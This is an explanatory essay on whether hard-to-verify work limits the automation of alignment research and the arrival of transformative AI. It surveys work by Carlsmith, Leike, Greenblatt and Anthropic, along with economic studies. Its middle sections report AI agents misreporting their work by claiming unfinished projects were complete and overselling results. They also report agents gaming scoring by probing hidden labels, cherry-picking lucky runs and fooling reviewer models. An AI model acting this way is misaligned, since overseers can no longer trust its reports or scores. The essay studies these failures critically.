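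Griffin, who wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains why the same problem might slow other AI research less. More direct feedback is often less safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Capabilities research gets feedback that is both reasonably direct and reasonably safe. Developers can't easily tell in advance whether an idea is good, but they can try it and see whether benchmark scores rise. Alignment research may have nothing between safe, indirect tests and a direct test that could be catastrophic. If so, automation could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and alignment might then fail even if it were solvable in principle.

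### Two remedies and how they could fail

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for this work. One is a training proxy, an easier-to-supervise task whose skills might carry over to the real one. For example, if the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, the proxy could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This proxy can only teach the agent about what the existing tests measure, so if they measure honesty badly, the agent learns the wrong thing. Developers also can't confirm that the skill carried over without grading the new experiments, which they couldn't do to begin with.

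The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI help or a better procedure to improve human judgment, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue until their disagreement comes down to one point, which a person judges. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. That is acceptable if each is easier than the original. Combining the answers is a bigger problem. Unlike a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every step is right, a safety estimate combines many probabilities that depend on each other in unknown ways, so the total can be wrong even when the answer to every part is good.

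An agent could reduce that problem by condensing a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check properly. Bowkis and colleagues would score these studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. But the score doesn't depend on whether those conclusions are true, so an error that runs through the original research would probably survive.

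### How far other fields share the problem

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that evaluation problems aren't unique to alignment. He points out that models flatter their users and cheat on tests in capabilities research too, which slows that research down. Companies also want AI to design products and cure cancer, so they have strong reasons to solve the problem.

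He thinks this reassurance has limits. If a model's cheating ruins a training run, the company can try again, but it may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety case. Companies might also focus on automating AI research before biology, so the general solution could arrive too late. Some alignment research may be harder to judge than other sciences. He sorts research by how people evaluate it.

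| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Showing that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether an overall case for safety holds up |

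Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy. He would therefore automate experimental work first, then use it to improve methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people spot them.

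This plan assumes that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't take much new conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about that, though he accepts that any safety case requires someone to use judgment to combine different kinds of evidence. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. therefore agree on where the difficulty lies, and disagree mainly about whether experiments can reduce it in time.

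### Making alignment measurable

Leike is more optimistic. He argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already turned much of alignment into numbers they can try to improve. In automated auditing, for example, one AI agent tries to draw bad behaviour out of a model and another model scores the result. Claude models improved quickly on this measure during 2025. He calls the measure very imperfect, but the best available. Where no number exists, he suggests writing a rubric and refining it until it is hard to exploit.

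He also thinks the goal is more modest than it looks. His team doesn't have to align a superintelligence directly, only a model that is as good as the team at alignment research and that the team can trust. People could still read and understand such a model's work, because it is in their own field. Carlsmith's partial reply is that people who judge a colleague's research usually know the colleague was trying to do good work, but they may not know that about an AI.

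Leike's observation that taste takes up little of his team's time partly supports his view. If taste took 5 percent of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster, but any further speedup would require spending less time on taste. The share of time also understates the importance of taste, because choosing the wrong question wastes all the work that follows.

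Ryan Greenblatt's experience suggests that the measurements may miss something. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the hardest parts of long, difficult projects, claimed to have finished, and wrote reports that made the work look better than it was. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted they hadn't. Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the reviewer was sometimes fooled, partly because runs with cheating could look better than honest ones.

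Greenblatt expects that models oversell their work mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If the grader can't see that a part is missing, the model gets a higher reward by leaving it out and not mentioning it. He bases this on his own use of two models on unusually hard tasks, and he hasn't tested the cause. Opus 4.5 oversold its work even though it was the best Claude model on Leike's auditing measure, so a good score there doesn't rule out the problem. In 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he saw would be much rarer within a year, but he thought it very likely to persist on tasks that experts disagree about and find hard to check.

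Developers may have to hand hard-to-verify tasks over to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses a future in which AI systems do nearly all safety work. It suggests that the first systems may not need to be perfect, because sufficiently careful and well-aligned ones would improve their successors. But people can't check that open-ended work well, and the essay acknowledges that nobody knows how good the first systems would have to be.

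### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two experiments at Anthropic test how far Leike's approach can go. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that mimics people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training data, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is to get the strong model to do better than its teacher:

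performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and the strong model scores 75 after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of comparisons between chatbot answers and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 after another five days, with 800 hours of agent work that cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on code.

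The 0.97 is probably a little inflated. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), the technical account of the experiment, that the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them learn from the test set. Some agents picked lucky training runs. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

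Anthropic then tried only one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 0.78 on the chat data, so Anthropic may never have tested the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4.

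The agents improved so quickly because the researchers had the correct labels and could score every attempt. People supervising an AI system that knows more than they do would not have such labels. Anthropic draws a similar lesson and expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested AI agents on more practical problems. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They tried to raise scores on several public benchmarks without seeing the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden. For all ten faults,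 training with the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Methods developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best score is the highest of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that human taste adds little when each attempt quickly gets a meaningful score.

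The study also shows how a measurable target can hide harm to other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. But on a test of following instructions, scores fell under the winning method for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because each drop was within the margin of error, though a drop in all ten cases is harder to attribute to chance.

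In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent for alignment on automated audits, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They also expect progress to slow when a fault shows up only after days of work.

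### When the researchers are copies of one model

A comment under Leike's post warns that copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. The commenter thinks this is a more serious obstacle than models lacking good enough taste on average.

Anthropic's agents tend to settle on similar ideas. In the first experiment, the nine agents quickly did so when they all started from the same instructions, and they made much less progress. Giving each one a different, vague starting point fixed most of this. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery shared one basic technique, and 95 percent of those for reducing power-seeking shared another. Scores still rose, and the agents sometimes switched when their benchmarks showed that another technique worked better. Without benchmarks, agents that all made the same mistake might appear to agree.

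The study's figure for cheating has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, mostly for rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may overlook tricks that it would classify as legitimate.

The two experiments support Leike's view for the parts of alignment that have good measurements, where AI can already do much of the work. They don't test the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is deciding whether all the measurements together show that a more capable system is safe. That step seems the most likely main bottleneck in alignment, because getting better scores doesn't show whether the scores measure the right thing.

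### More code, few extra releases

The argument that verification is a bottleneck for transformative AI starts from the gap between models' very fast progress on tasks with an answer key, such as mathematics problems, and their much smaller effect on finished software. We would expect this gap if hard-to-check work is holding models back.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The gains were smaller at stages closer to the finished product. According to Quartz (2026), conversational assistants increased lines of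 code by 741 percent, code submitted for review by 65 percent and finished releases by 20 percent.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that they mostly have to work together. A standard formula with that elasticity, giving both kinds of effort equal weight, is:

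output = (0.5 × AI effort⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling the AI effort raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, which is about the most that any increase could achieve. The estimate comes from tools that still need people at several steps, so it could change as agents take over those steps.

Human checking is probably part of this bottleneck, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. People also have to approve releases, and customers have to want them. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Better checking wouldn't give users more time for apps. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that activity in open-source projects rose briefly after they adopted AI and then declined. It found no sign of a broad fall in code quality, which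 weakens the idea that unnoticed bad code is the main problem.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI might become transformative without first mastering hard-to-check work if it speeds up AI research enough, since that research has plenty of benchmarks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find improvements. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent:

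total feedback = (algorithms → new improvements) + (algorithms → capabilities) × (capabilities → new improvements)

If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless the numbers of researchers and chips increase. With invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Raising the last value to 0.9 brings the total to 1.02. A lack of research taste would keep the last value low because AI could help with only part of the research, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would also keep it low.

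Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them cautioned that the calibration was a first draft and "very loose", and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

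The crossing might not be visible either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which small improvements can start to compound before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast without compounding, for example because companies buy more chips.

AI might speed up AI research without transforming the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving a benchmark score in AI research, from the broader abilities that other work needs. Agents could excel at the narrow abilities while improving slowly at the broader ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help pick apples, and a common view is that they have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

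### Other explanations for slow gains

At least four other things could hold back transformative AI. Better checking would help with some of them.

| Explanation | How it slows progress | Would better checking help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | Small mistakes add up over many steps | Yes, because the model could find a mistake and try again |
| Long tasks | Results come late, and one result covers many decisions | Partly, if there are checks along the way |
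| Limited computing power | Training and experiments need chips and electricity | Only by avoiding wasted experiments |
| Slow adoption | Firms, regulators and customers take time to change | Partly, where they hold back because they can't judge the work |

Reliability is hard to separate from verification because unreliability does the most damage when nobody can tell which step failed. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. If a perfect check caught each mistake and allowed one retry, its success rate would rise to 95 percent.

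The same may be true of long tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt and made progress for up to 48 hours. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had six days but no score, and they stopped exploring early. The tasks and models differed, but length alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

Computing power is a limit that depends less on verification. AI companies spend much of their computing power on experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on having more of it. Electricity and money may limit its future growth. A verifier can't make a large training run cheaper, though better judgment about which runs to try would yield more progress from the same chips.

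Adoption can lag even if every technical problem is solved. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does, because regulation or slow change inside firms could keep people doing the work. For software, Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. If the time goes to a manual approval that nobody has reconsidered, the firm can remove the delay without any advance in AI. But if it goes to judging whether the work is good, the delay will last until people have a better way to judge it.
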